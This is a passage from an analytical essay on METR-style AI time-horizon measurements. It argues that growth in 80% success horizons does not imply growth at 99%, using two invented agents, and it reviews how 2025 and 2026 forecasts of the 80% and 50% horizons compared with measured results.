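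Results on individual long tasks show the gap without relying on a fitted curve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looked at 19 software tasks in METR's suite with estimated human times of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten only some of the time, and five never. If later models solve many of those ten reliably, the 80% horizon could grow very quickly even if they solve few tasks that Opus 4.6 never solved.

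### Why growth at 80% doesn't establish growth at 99%

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar. This holds exactly if every model has the same slope, since each horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. But a modest change in slope can send the thresholds in opposite directions. The 99% horizons below come from METR's logistic curve, for two invented agents:

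| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 5 hours | 1 hour | 87 seconds |
| Newer agent | 16 hours | 2 hours | 58 seconds |

The newer agent's 80% horizon is twice as long as the older agent's, but its 99% horizon is a third shorter. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons rises from five to eight here, which is well within the range of METR's published pairs.

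The failures that keep an agent below 99% may also have different causes from those that keep it below 80%. An agent that fails one run in 50 for reasons unrelated to the task's length, such as a misread instruction or a crashed tool, can't reach 99% at any length. Developers could keep doubling its 80% horizon by making it better at difficult work, but its 99% horizon would stay at zero until they fixed those failures. Fixing them would do little for the 80% horizon.

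Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' consistency improved much less than their success rates, which is another reason not to assume equal progress at every threshold. But they didn't sort their tests by task length, so their results don't measure a 99% horizon.

### Forecasts of the 80% horizon

Early forecasts of the 80% horizon were too high. The fastest curve in the *AI 2027* scenario reached four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year, soon after METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's LessWrong thread compared the two figures and couldn't see how any model would reach four hours in time. The best 80% horizon METR had published by the end of the year was 32 minutes, less than a seventh of the forecast. But Mythos Preview reached about three hours in tests three months later.

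Forecasts for 2026 look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, collected median predictions of 3 to 3.5 hours for the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026. METR's results for Mythos Preview had already reached the bottom of that range in May. If the 80% horizon continued to double every four months from March, when METR tested the model, it would reach nearly 15 hours by the end of December. An 80% horizon of 3.5 hours at that point would mean that progress had almost stopped.

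The newest measurements don't show which is closer. If the working week that Faisal reports is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from just under three hours to eight hours, depending on the ratio between the two horizons. The low end is about the same as Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, and the high end is more than twice the median forecasts. METR's new suite also contains different tasks, so an 80% horizon measured on it would not be strictly comparable with the one the forecasters were predicting.

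Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake about the 50% horizon. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. A horizon of one working week (about 40 hours) in November would be at the top of her January range but well short of her March guess.

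Cotra also questions whether horizons of several weeks will mean much. People can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, but they routinely divide a month-long software project into parts. Once agents can consistently do tasks of, say, 80 hours, groups of them might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. If it works even partly, agents with an 80-hour horizon at 50% success would still need their work checked, since half of the parts would be wrong.
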